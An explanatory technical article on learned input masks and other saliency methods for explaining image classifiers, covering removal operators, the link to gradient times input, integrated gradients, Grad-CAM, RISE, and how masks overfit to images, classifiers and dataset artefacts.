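# Learned input masks and saliency weights, and how they overfit

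## Classifiers, masks and the training distribution

A learned input mask is a set of weights between 0 and 1, one for each part of an input such as a photograph or a sentence, that indicates how much a trained classifier depends on each part. Researchers keep the classifier fixed, replace parts of the input according to the weights, and adjust the weights by gradient descent until the classifier keeps its prediction with very little of the input left, or loses it with very little removed. The result looks like a heatmap over the input, which people read as an explanation of the prediction. Learned masks are one branch of a family of explanation methods that work by withholding features from a model and observing its output. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 such methods in *Explaining by Removing*.

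The weights are optimised, so they can overfit, much as a classifier's parameters can. It is less obvious what they overfit to, since a mask depends on an image, a classifier, a training procedure and a dataset.

### The classifier and its gradients

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns one score for each class. For an image classifier, $x$ is a grid of pixel values, and the classes might be the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A final softmax step usually turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Softmax makes results a little harder to interpret, because the probability of "truck" can rise when the evidence for a truck grows or when the score of another class falls. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the raw scores for that reason. *Interpretable Explanations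 of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017), which introduced the kind of image mask described here, used the softmax probability.

Training sets the parameters of $f$. A *fixed classifier* is a trained model whose parameters stay the same while the mask is learned.

Both jobs use backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus backwards from the score. A network computes its score through a sequence of simple operations, and the computer stores every intermediate value. It then works back through the operations, multiplying the derivative so far by the derivative of each one. If a quantity feeds into several later operations, the computer adds up their contributions. This gives the derivative of the score with respect to every upstream quantity. Training uses the derivatives for the parameters, but Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) note in *Automatic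 Differentiation in Machine Learning* that the same backward pass can also give the derivatives for the input. (Displayed as an image, these form a gradient saliency map.) A mask is also upstream of the score, so its derivatives can be computed the same way while $f$ stays fixed.

Backpropagation makes it practical to learn a mask by gradient descent. Fong and Vedaldi used masks of 28 by 28 values for GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and took 300 gradient steps per image. Estimating each gradient by changing one value at a time would take 785 runs of the classifier per step, or about 235,000 runs per image. With backpropagation, computing the full gradient often takes only four to five times as much computation as a single evaluation, according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), which reduces the total to the equivalent of perhaps 1,500 runs. However, backpropagation needs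 more memory, since the computer has to store intermediate values until the backward pass has used them.

### Masks, removal and the two objectives

Write $m$ for the mask, with one value $m_i$ between 0 and 1 for each feature. A value of 1 keeps the feature and a value of 0 removes it. "Removes" needs care, because most classifiers accept only complete inputs: an image with a hole in it still has to have some numbers in the hole. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, state plainly that nobody can remove information without replacing it. The rule for the replacement is the *removal operator*:

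$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i m_i + a_i (1 - m_i)$$

Here $a$ is the replacement and $\tilde{x}$ is the masked input that goes into the classifier. Common choices for $a$ are a constant colour, random noise, a blurred copy of the image, or plausible content filled in by a generative model.

The choice of $a$ has a direct effect on what a mask can find. Applying the chain rule to the formula gives the derivative of a class score $s$ with respect to one mask value:

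$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial m_i} = (x_i - a_i)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial \tilde{x}_i}$$

If a feature already equals its replacement, as when a grey pixel is replaced with grey, the first factor is zero and gradient descent gets no signal about that feature, however much the classifier depends on it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. With the replacement $(0, 0)$, removing either feature takes the output from 1 to 0, so both look essential. If only the replacement changes, to $(1, 0)$, removing the first feature has no effect and the second gets all the credit.

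Covert and colleagues argue that blurring does not fully remove a feature, because the blurred region still depends on the original pixels. Blurring removes fine detail but leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains mostly intact.

Given a removal operator, researchers learn masks under one of two objectives. The *deletion objective* is to find the smallest part of the input whose removal destroys the prediction. The *preservation objective* is to find the smallest part that is enough on its own to preserve the prediction. In both cases, a penalty on the size of that part keeps it small. Deletion masks therefore consist mostly of ones with a few low values, and preservation masks mostly of zeros with a few high values.

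Preservation and deletion masks can pick out different regions. Suppose a photograph contains two dogs, either of which is enough for the label "dog". A preservation mask can keep one dog and discard the other, while a deletion mask has to remove both. On real photographs, Wagner and colleagues observed that deletion generally needed fewer pixels than preservation, which suggests that the evidence in most of their images was easier to disrupt than to reproduce.

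### One photograph

Fong and Vedaldi learned a deletion mask for a photograph of a spoon and a jar full of sauce, labelled "chocolate sauce". They removed parts of the image by blurring them, so the optimisation searched for the smallest region that, once blurred, would make GoogLeNet's probability for "chocolate sauce" collapse. It selected the spoon, although one would expect it to select the jar.

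They then tested this without the mask, by manually perturbing a box around the jar and a box around the spoon, and the spoon box did lower the score more. They suggest this is because ImageNet's "chocolate sauce" pictures contain more spoons than jars, which appeared to be true when they looked through some of them. They didn't count, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed. The evidence for the spoon's larger effect is stronger, because the hand-drawn boxes depend much less on the optimiser than the mask does.

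A preservation mask for the same photograph would keep as little of the image as possible while maintaining the score. It might keep only the spoon, or some of the jar too. A deletion mask shows that the classifier needs the spoon when the rest of the picture is present, but testing whether the spoon is enough by itself requires a preservation mask. The deletion result therefore doesn't establish Fong and Vedaldi's description of the spoon as a "minimally sufficient" part.

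Some parts of an image also lower the classifier's score for its class. When Fong and Vedaldi obscured a box around the back bumper in a photograph of a truck, the truck probability rose from 0.717 to 0.850. A preservation mask can raise the score by removing these parts. In one example in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), a region covering about 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image. So a high score on the kept region doesn't mean that the mask has captured how the classifier scored the full image.

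### Overfitting and the source of the data

The *training distribution* is the source of the training examples, such as a particular set of websites or the scanners at a particular group of hospitals. Researchers usually split the collected data at random, train on one portion and test on the other. A classifier *overfits* when it gets the training examples right but fresh examples from the same source wrong, because it has learned accidental details of individual training examples. A random test split is a good way to detect this.

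The same test cannot detect another kind of failure. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate it in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In their training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network trained on these images classified new images from the same source very well. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes.

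At least three rules solve the original task: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three agree on the images the source produces, so they have the same accuracy on any test set from that source, however large. Only data from another source can distinguish them, such as images with the positions or sizes scrambled. The choice of rule also depended on the type of network. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network could not have learned the position rule, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image.

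Position in that dataset is a *dataset artefact*, a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset because of how the data were collected, but doesn't predict it elsewhere. Real datasets have artefacts too. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) reports that many of the horse pictures in a well-known image competition had a copyright watermark, which organisers and participants overlooked for years. Good accuracy on test data from the same source cannot reveal an artefact, because the test data contain it too, so relying on it also improves accuracy there.

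Test accuracy also doesn't measure how a classifier behaves on masked images. A photograph with a grey patch or a pool of blur is usually an *out-of-distribution input*, meaning one that the training distribution would almost never produce. Nothing in training or testing constrained the classifier's output on such an image. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) takes the strict position that an explanation of how a model behaves on its operational data may not use any out-of-distribution input. The case for allowing them is that $f$ has a definite output on every input, and probing it with unusual ones is a legitimate way to learn about it. That seems right, but how $f$ behaves on grey-patched photographs may have little bearing on how it behaves on ordinary ones, which is normally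 what people want explained.

### What the classifier used and what indicates the class

People use masks to ask what this classifier used to reach its prediction, or what in the input truly indicates the class. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) separates these questions for Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the features by averaging what each one adds. The paper's results carry over to masks because both methods have to fill in absent features. The "interventional" variant of Shapley values fills them in without regard to the features that are present, while the "observational" variant uses values that are likely given those features.

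Chen and colleagues used loan applications as a case where the model itself is the object of interest. They fitted a model that predicts default, produced an interventional and an observational ranking of each applicant's features by importance, and set the features one after another to the population average. The predicted risk fell much faster under the interventional ranking, because the observational ranking gives some credit to features that the model doesn't use but that correlate with ones it does. Changing those unused features would not lower an applicant's predicted risk.

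As an example where the goal is to learn about the world rather than the model, they took the activity levels of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40. The fitted model was sparse, so it tended to pick one gene from a correlated group, and a faithful account of that model leaves out the others even when one of them is the true cause.

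As in the loan example, a mask with a constant replacement ignores correlations between features and measures how $f$ responds, so at best it shows what the classifier used. The spoon mask can be entirely correct in this sense and still mislead anyone who uses it to learn how to recognise chocolate sauce.

The mask cannot show whether the spoon is an artefact. That depends on how well the association between spoons and chocolate sauce holds in images from other sources. Spoons appear near chocolate sauce in kitchens as well as in ImageNet, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that many shortcuts start from natural relationships like this, such as cows standing on grass.

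The two questions may have different answers even when the classifier is very accurate. A network that reaches 100% accuracy on data whose labelling rule researchers wrote themselves may still have learned some other association that gives the same labels. For this reason, *AttributionLab* (2023), a set of synthetic tests for attribution methods, uses hand-designed networks as well as designed data.

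Even when classifiers agree, their masks may not show what indicates the class. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models with equivalent predictions can have substantially different feature attributions if they are of different types, such as decision trees and linear models, with a gap of 0.92 standard deviations over 93,510 comparisons. When models of the same type shared a training split, their attributions correlated perfectly, so for those models the difference came from the type of model rather than chance in training. This explanation fits neural networks less well, because their attributions also varied from one network to another. If two classifiers give the same answers for different reasons, a correct mask for one will be wrong for the other, and at most one of the two masks can match what indicates the class.

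A mask can overfit in four ways. It can overfit to one image and the network's quirks on that image. In the worst case, the result is an *adversarial mask*, which changes the prediction through the pattern it adds rather than the evidence it removes. It can overfit to one classifier and highlight features that an equally accurate classifier does not use. If a second network is trained to produce the masks, they can overfit to that network's training. Finally, a mask can overfit to a dataset by correctly marking an artefact that the classifier learned from that dataset.

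## How a learned mask relates to a gradient saliency map

Gradient saliency maps are older than learned masks and take much less compute, since a single backward pass produces the whole map. One common type of gradient map is exactly the first step of learning a mask, so any advantage a mask has over it must come from the later steps.

### From one gradient to a sum of gradients

If $f$ is the score of a single class, the *gradient map* consists of the derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$. A large value means a small change to pixel $x_i$ would change the score a lot.

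If removed features become zero, the masked input is $x \odot m$, where $\odot$ means multiplying feature by feature. The mask derivative from the previous section, taken at the full mask where every $m_i = 1$, then reduces to

$$\left.\frac{\partial f(x \odot m)}{\partial m_i}\right|_{m=1} = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

This quantity is called *gradient times input*. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, reported that multiplying the gradient by the input improved saliency maps substantially. They interpreted the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero.

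Fong and Vedaldi derived this link and described mask learning as a way of extracting the same kind of information over many gradient evaluations. The simplest deletion objective shows how the information accumulates:

$$L(m) = \lambda \sum_i (1 - m_i) + f(x \odot m)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the price of removing one feature. Write $g_i(m)$ for the derivative of $f(x \odot m)$ with respect to $m_i$. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ lowers $m_i$ by $\eta\,(g_i(m) - \lambda)$ at each step. Starting from the full mask, and ignoring the limits at 0 and 1, the amount removed after $T$ steps is

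$$1 - m_i^{(T)} = \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left( g_i(m^{(t)}) - \lambda \right)$$

So the mask is a running total of gradients, each measured on a slightly different masked input, minus the price. The first gradient in the total is gradient times input. (The full procedure, which the next section covers, adds a smoothness penalty and a more elaborate optimiser.)

### A linear classifier

Take $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2 - 2x_3$, so the weights are $w = (3, 1, -2)$, and the input $x = (1, 2, 1)$. The three features contribute 3, 2 and −2, for a total score of 3. The objective becomes

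$$L(m) = 3\lambda + (3 - \lambda)\,m_1 + (2 - \lambda)\,m_2 + (-2 - \lambda)\,m_3$$

Each mask value appears in its own term, so minimising the objective means setting $m_i$ to 0 where the coefficient is positive and to 1 where it is negative. The best mask therefore removes exactly the features whose contribution exceeds $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 2.5$ it removes $x_1$ and the score falls from 3 to 0. At $\lambda = 1$ it removes $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the score falls to −2. It does not remove $x_3$ at any positive $\lambda$, because that would raise the score.

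In this model $g_i$ doesn't depend on the mask, so every step of descent adds the same numbers. The learned mask is gradient times input with a threshold at $\lambda$. The threshold loses information, since at $\lambda = 1$ both $x_1$ and $x_2$ get a mask value of 0, although one contributes 3 and the other 2. Repeating the gradient step doesn't help with a linear classifier, so it can only help with the nonlinear parts of a network.

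The plain gradient does worse on this example because it equals $(3, 1, -2)$ for every input. When $x_1$ is 0, it contributes nothing, but the gradient map still has its largest value there. Gradient times input then gives $(0, 2, -2)$, and the learned mask leaves $x_1$ unchanged. Fong and Vedaldi conclude that the gradient of a linear classifier cannot be interpreted as saliency. They add that nonlinear networks have a milder version of the problem, which could explain why gradient maps have large values in parts of an image with no obvious evidence.

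That conclusion seems right if saliency means contribution to the score. The gradient map correctly shows which feature would change the score most if altered slightly, which can be useful. Gradient times input has the limitation described earlier, that it assigns no contribution to a pixel that already equals its replacement, here zero.

### Two redundant features

Now suppose that either of two features is enough for the full score, as in the photograph with two dogs. A small version is $f(x) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $x = (1, 1)$. Since $x_1 + x_2 = 2$ is well above the limit of 1, small changes to the features don't affect the score, so the gradient and gradient times input are zero for both features. Removing either feature alone also leaves the score at 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network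 with this behaviour to illustrate *saturation*, where the output has stopped responding to features that produced it.

For a mask, only the sum $s = m_1 + m_2$ matters, and the deletion objective is

$$L = \lambda (2 - s) + \min(1, s)$$

Its value is 1 with both features kept ($s = 2$), $1 + \lambda$ with one kept ($s = 1$), and $2\lambda$ with neither kept ($s = 0$), so removing both is best whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.5.

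Gradient descent that starts at the full mask never reaches the mask where the objective is 0.5. The score contributes no gradient at the full mask, so only the penalty acts on the mask values, and it pushes them up when they are already at their maximum. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the objective would have to rise from 1 to 1.25 before falling to 0.5, and gradient descent with small steps doesn't increase the objective.

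With the same classifier, input and objective, the learned mask depends on where descent starts. From $(0.4, 0.4)$, the sum is below 1, so the score responds to both features and descent takes both mask values to 0. From $(0.6, 0.6)$, descent takes them back to $(1, 1)$.

Fong and Vedaldi avoid the flat region by starting from a mask that already destroys the prediction. This mask blurs a circle at the centre of the image, just large enough to lower the score by 99%. This would work in the two-feature example, but starting from the centre could favour objects in the middle of the image when several masks do equally well.

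The preservation objective has a different problem on this function. Its loss, $\lambda s - \min(1, s)$, is lowest at $s = 1$ for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so every mask whose two values add up to 1 is optimal. These include keeping $x_1$ alone, keeping $x_2$ alone, and $(0.5, 0.5)$, which descent reaches from the full mask. Descent from $(0.8, 0)$ would reach $(0.9, 0.1)$, and someone looking at that mask would probably conclude that $x_2$ hardly matters.

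Deletion masks also have ties when the classifier needs both features. With $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ and $\lambda$ below 1, removing either feature alone lowers the objective to $\lambda$, which is better than removing neither (1) or both ($2\lambda$). Descent from the full mask lowers both mask values equally and stalls at $(\lambda, \lambda)$, which is worse than either solution. Any slight asymmetry then leads descent to remove one feature or the other, so which one is highlighted can be arbitrary.

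Each of these tied masks is correct if read narrowly. For example, $x_1$ alone does preserve the redundant classifier's score. But a feature outside the mask isn't necessarily irrelevant. One precaution is to learn the mask from several starting points and compare both the masks and their objective values. If different masks reach the same value, the optimum isn't unique, and if they reach different values, some of the runs got stuck.

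### Integrated gradients

*Integrated gradients* handles saturation by averaging gradients along a path, where gradient times input uses only the gradient at the end. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and move in a straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

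The point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is the masked input when every mask value equals $\alpha$ and the baseline $x'$ is the replacement. Integrated gradients therefore averages the mask derivative as the whole mask rises uniformly from 0 to 1. A learned mask also combines gradients from many masked inputs, but the optimisation determines which ones.

For the redundant features, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, each gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second half, so each feature gets 0.5. Integrated gradients also works where a single feature saturates the score. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Gradient times input assigns the feature about 0.034, while integrated gradients assigns it the whole difference in score from the baseline, about 0.993.

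The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, which is called *completeness*. A computer approximates the integral with a sum, so we can use completeness to check the approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear.

Attributions computed along any smooth path from the baseline to the input satisfy completeness, so completeness doesn't show that the total has been divided correctly. In the redundant example, a path that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives all the credit to $x_1$, and the opposite order gives it all to $x_2$. The same ambiguity produces tied preservation masks. Integrated gradients resolves it by convention, using a straight path that treats interchangeable features equally.

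The convention isn't always obviously right. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$. If we instead change the features from baseline to input one at a time and average over the possible orders, each feature gets half. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

The baseline also matters. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, used a grey baseline and observed many false positives on white and black pixels, where the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is large.

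They also used integrated gradients to learn masks. At each step, their method, I-GOS, averages the gradient over mask values between the current mask and an empty one, and uses that average as the direction of descent. In the redundant example, their formula gives about $1/8$ per feature at the full mask, where the ordinary gradient is zero. Descent can leave the full mask if $\lambda$ is below $1/8$. If $\lambda$ is between $1/8$ and $1/2$, removing both features is still the best solution, but small steps from the full mask don't reach it. This fits their report that I-GOS sometimes stops at a local optimum on real images.

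Qi and colleagues compared I-GOS with ordinary mask learning on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using the image classifier VGG19. They started from a blurred copy of each photograph, restored its pixels in the order given by the heatmap, and averaged the class probability over the steps. At full resolution, I-GOS scored 0.525 and the ordinary mask 0.416, where higher is better.

However, I-GOS also adds random noise while averaging the gradients, and its score dropped to 0.419 without the noise, so the new direction alone explains very little of the improvement at full resolution. The evidence for the new direction is stronger with masks of 28 by 28 values, where I-GOS without noise scored 0.563 against 0.534.

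### Grad-CAM, occlusion and RISE

*Grad-CAM* applies a similar idea inside a convolutional network. A convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps $A^k$, each a grid that records how strongly one learned pattern responds at each position. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map, averages it over all positions to get a single weight $\alpha_k$, and computes

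$$\max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

This is gradient times input, with a layer's activations in place of the pixels and the gradients averaged over space. Taking the maximum with zero discards evidence against the class. People usually use the last convolutional layer. According to *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021), they expect it to offer the best compromise between high-level meaning and spatial detail.

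The resulting maps are coarse, at 14 by 14 for VGG19 and 7 by 7 for ResNet50, another standard image classifier. Sarpong and Commey note that the averaging can also make the map misrepresent the prediction. A variant called HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies gradients and activations position by position.

*Occlusion* needs no gradients. It covers one patch of the image at a time, runs the classifier, and records how far the score falls. The result is easy to interpret, but it only shows the effect of removing one patch from an otherwise complete image. If the image contains two dogs far apart and either is enough to keep the score high, covering one small patch doesn't lower the score, so both dogs look unimportant. A learned mask can remove both at once, if the optimisation finds that solution.

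*RISE* covers many random parts of the image at once. It generates $N$ random masks, each keeping a feature with probability $p$, and weights each mask by the score of the masked image:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N p} \sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x \odot m^{(n)})\, m_i^{(n)}$$

For a large number of masks, this is the average score among the masks that keep feature $i$. In the redundant example with $p = 0.5$, both $x_1$ and $x_2$ get a value of 1. A third feature that the classifier ignores gets 0.75, because three quarters of the masks keep at least one of the useful features. So the ranking is right, but a high value alone doesn't mean that a feature matters. RISE doesn't need a starting point and can't get stuck in a flat region, but its result depends on the distribution of the random masks.

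| Method | What it requires | Cost per image | What can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Gradients for the input | One forward and backward pass | The effect of a very small change |
| Gradient times input | Gradients for the input | One forward and backward pass | The estimated effect of setting a feature to zero, against the actual effect |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients for the input and a baseline | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | Whether the attributions add up to the difference in score |
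| Grad-CAM | Activations and gradients of a convolutional layer | One forward and backward pass | No stated objective |
| Occlusion | Outputs only | One forward pass per patch | The fall in score for each patch |
| RISE | Outputs only | Thousands of forward passes | The average score when a feature is kept, using fresh random masks |
| Learned mask | Gradients for the input and a removal operator | Hundreds of forward and backward passes | The score on the masked input and the size of the mask |

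Qi and colleagues timed several of these methods for ResNet50 on one 2019-era graphics card. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients took under a second per image, an ordinary learned mask took about 17 seconds, and RISE with 8,000 masks took about 62 seconds. Newer hardware would shorten these times, but their order depends mostly on how many passes each method makes through the network.

The extra cost of a learned mask buys an objective that applies to the mask as a whole. Anyone can apply the mask, run the classifier and see whether the score has collapsed. The heatmap from Grad-CAM makes no comparable prediction until someone adds a rule for turning it into a removal. (A separate check, which a later section covers, is whether a map changes when the classifier's parameters are randomised.)

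Fong and Vedaldi added such a rule to compare several methods. They drew the tightest box around the high values of each heatmap, blurred the inside, and looked for the smallest box that suppressed the score by a given amount. Learned masks produced the smallest boxes on average at all four suppression levels, from 80% to 99%. But the masks were optimised for a similar goal, so this is better evidence that the optimisation worked than that masks are more accurate explanations in general.

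They got a different ranking when they tested whether each heatmap's highest point fell on the labelled object in photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. Occlusion succeeded 44.5% of the time, Grad-CAM 41.1%, learned masks 37.5% and the gradient map 36.4%. They didn't expect masks to do especially well on this test, since a deletion mask is trained to find the smallest decisive region, which may be a correlated object such as the chocolate-sauce spoon. That is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't explain all of the errors, because they also found that the penalties on size and roughness kept masks from highlighting very small objects.

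## Learning a mask for one image

Fong and Vedaldi learned their masks by minimising the sum of three terms: how much of the image the mask removes, how rough the mask is, and how much of the class probability survives. The terms have different units, so the user has to decide how much extra area or roughness is worth a given drop in probability. Much of the later work is aimed at avoiding that decision or making it matter less.

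### The objective and the algorithm

The full objective is

$$L(m) = \lambda_1 \sum_i (1 - m_i) + \lambda_2 \sum_i \lVert \nabla m_i \rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\tilde{x}_\tau)\big]$$

The first term increases by $\lambda_1$ for every mask value that falls from 1 to 0. In the second term, $\nabla m_i$ stands for the horizontal and vertical differences between a mask value and its neighbours. Raising the size of each difference to the power $\beta$ and adding up the results gives the *total variation* penalty, which is small for a smooth mask. The third term is the probability of class $c$ on the masked photograph, averaged over small random shifts $\tau$ of the photograph.

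For GoogLeNet, the optimisation goes like this:

1. Start from the mask described earlier, which blurs a circle at the centre.
2. Shift the photograph by a random 0 to 3 pixels.
3. Enlarge the 28 by 28 mask eightfold, to the 224 by 224 size of the photograph, and smooth it with a Gaussian filter.
4. Blur the photograph where the mask is low, using a Gaussian with a standard deviation of up to 10 pixels.
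5. Run the classifier, compute the objective and backpropagate to the mask values.
6. Update the mask values with Adam, keeping them between 0 and 1, and return to step 2 until 300 updates are complete.

Adam is an optimiser that divides each value's recent average gradient by the gradient's typical size. At the learning rate of 0.1 used here, a mask value can go from 0 to 1 in about ten steps even if its gradient is tiny. The resulting mask therefore differs from the exact running total of gradients that plain gradient descent would give.

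Since 784 mask values control 50,176 pixels, the mask cannot contain much detail finer than about 8 pixels. The random shifts move the photograph, so a pattern that works only when it lines up with particular pixels stops working. The coarse mask and the shifts, like the smoothness penalty, are meant to prevent adversarial masks.

Anyone who reimplements this should be aware that the blur formula printed in the 2017 paper blurs most where the mask is 1, which contradicts the rest of the method. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* has a consistent version, where the width of the blur is proportional to $1 - m_i$.

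### What the weights do

Fong and Vedaldi usually set $\lambda_1 = 10^{-4}$, $\lambda_2 = 10^{-2}$ and $\beta = 3$. To see what these values mean, we can compute both sums over the 784 coarse mask values.

Removing the entire image adds only 0.078 to the loss through the area penalty. If the classifier starts at a probability of 0.9, the penalty does little to limit the removal until that probability has mostly collapsed. After that, the penalty restores the parts of the image that don't affect the prediction. This is important because the optimisation starts with a whole circle removed, and with $\lambda_1 = 0$ little would bring back the irrelevant pixels inside it.

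If $\lambda_1$ is too high, the best mask removes nothing. At $\lambda_1 = 10^{-2}$, for example, removing 90 of the 784 values adds a penalty of 0.9, as much as leaving the prediction intact. No mask that removes more than about 11% of the image could then do better than the full mask, so a large object would get no explanation.

At the usual settings, the smoothness penalty is much stronger than the area penalty. A square hole of 7 by 7 values with sharp edges adds about 0.005 to the loss for area and 0.28 for roughness. Softening the edges reduces the roughness penalty. With $\beta = 3$, a drop from 1 to 0 spread over four equal steps gets $4 \times (1/4)^3 = 1/16$ of the penalty for a single jump, though with $\beta = 1$ the penalty would be the same. A checkerboard over the whole mask would add about 15 to the loss, while the probability can fall by at most 1, so the smoothness penalty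 effectively rules out such patterns.

If $\lambda_2$ is too high, the mask becomes a broad, shallow dip that misses thin or small objects, because only a uniform mask avoids the smoothness penalty entirely. If it is too low, the mask can break up into fine patterns that disrupt the classifier without covering the evidence. Qi and colleagues measured the effect by dropping the smoothness penalty from I-GOS. They computed an *insertion score* (higher is better) with the test described earlier, which restores pixels to a blurred image, and a *deletion score* (lower is better) with the reverse test, which removes pixels from the original. On VGG19 at full resolution, the masks learned without the penalty were slightly better at destroying the prediction, with the deletion score falling from 0.034 to 0.031, but much worse at finding evidence that could support it, with the insertion score falling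 from 0.525 to 0.371.

The overall strength of the penalties has a modest effect on average scores. When Qi and colleagues multiplied both weights by 100, keeping their ratio fixed, the ordinary mask's deletion score, averaged over many images, rose from 0.106 to 0.134, and its average insertion score fell from 0.534 to 0.521. Individual masks may have changed a lot more.

### How well the masks locate objects

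Fong and Vedaldi also tested how well masks locate the labelled object. For about 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, they thresholded each heatmap, drew a box around what remained, and compared that box with one drawn by a person. They counted an error if the area shared by the two boxes was less than half their combined area.

They tried three thresholding rules, each tuned on separate images. Learned masks had errors of 43.1% to 44.0%, compared with 47.5% to 48.1% for Grad-CAM and 48.6% to 51.2% for occlusion. The plain gradient ranged from 41.7% to 46.0%, so whether it beat a learned mask depended on the rule. Excitation backprop passes the class score backwards through the network as a set of probabilities. It had the lowest error under two of the three rules, at 38.7% and 39.0%.

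Masks did worse in the *pointing game*, the COCO test described earlier. Contrastive excitation backprop, a variant that subtracts evidence for other classes, scored 51.0%, against 37.5% for masks and 27.9% for always pointing at the centre of the image.

Fong and Vedaldi defended the results of both tests by arguing that a minimal mask is meant to mark the smallest decisive region, not the whole object. This explains the box errors well. If a mask correctly marks a dog's face as decisive, and the face fills a third of the labelled box, then even a box drawn perfectly around the face has an overlap of only one third with the labelled box and counts as an error.

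It explains the pointing errors less well, since a point on the dog's face is still on the dog. A minimal mask should only miss when the decisive region lies outside the object. One of the paper's baselines supports this. They blurred circles of various sizes, took the 10% that lowered the score most, and pointed at the centre of the smallest of these. This method has roughly the same goal as a deletion mask but uses no gradient descent or penalties. It scored 42.3%, so perhaps 5 of the 13.5 percentage points between masks and the best method come from the optimisation or the penalties, although the two procedures also differ in other ways.

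Masks can also test hypotheses about a classifier. After noticing that animal faces seemed to matter more than feet, Fong and Vedaldi averaged the mask values around labelled eyes and feet in 3,558 photographs. In all 76 animal classes, the masks removed more around the eyes, as shown by lower mask values there. Values at the feet were 3.82 times those at the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times for bison.

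### Fixing the area

*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (the 2019 follow-up by Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi) removes the need to balance the three terms. If we double $\lambda_1$ in the original objective, we get a different mask and no clear way of saying which of the two is better. The follow-up instead fixes the fraction $a$ of the image to keep, and looks for the mask of that size with the highest class score:

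$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \sum_i m_i = a n}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; f_c(\tilde{x})$$

Here $n$ is the number of pixels and $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of masks that are smooth by construction. Of two masks with the same area, the one with the higher score is better.

Gradient descent cannot easily keep an exact count of pixels, so the method enforces the area by sorting. It sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and compares them with a template $r_a$ that contains the right number of zeros followed by the right number of ones:

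$$R_a(m) = \lVert \operatorname{sort}(m) - r_a \rVert^2$$

Suppose a mask has the four values 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and should keep a quarter of the image. The sorted values are (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9) and the template is (0, 0, 0, 1), so the penalty is $0.01 + 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.42$. Reducing the penalty raises the 0.9 and lowers the other three values. A penalty on the average alone would be zero for a mask with 0.25 everywhere, whereas this one also makes the mask nearly binary. The penalty's weight starts at 300 and doubles twice during the optimisation, but it only needs to be large enough to hold the area in place, so its exact value has little effect on the mask.

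Smoothness needs a different construction. Ordinary smoothing replaces each value by a weighted average of its neighbours, which would turn an isolated 1 into something much smaller and undo the binary mask. The follow-up instead takes the *largest* weighted neighbour:

$$m(u) = \max_v \; k(u - v)\, \bar{m}(v)$$

The kernel $k$ equals 1 at its centre and falls off smoothly, and $\bar{m}$ is a coarser mask that the optimisation adjusts. Where $\bar{m}$ is 1, the final mask is also 1, and the final mask cannot change more steeply than the kernel. A strict maximum passes its gradient to only one neighbour, so the method uses a soft maximum that spreads the gradient over several.

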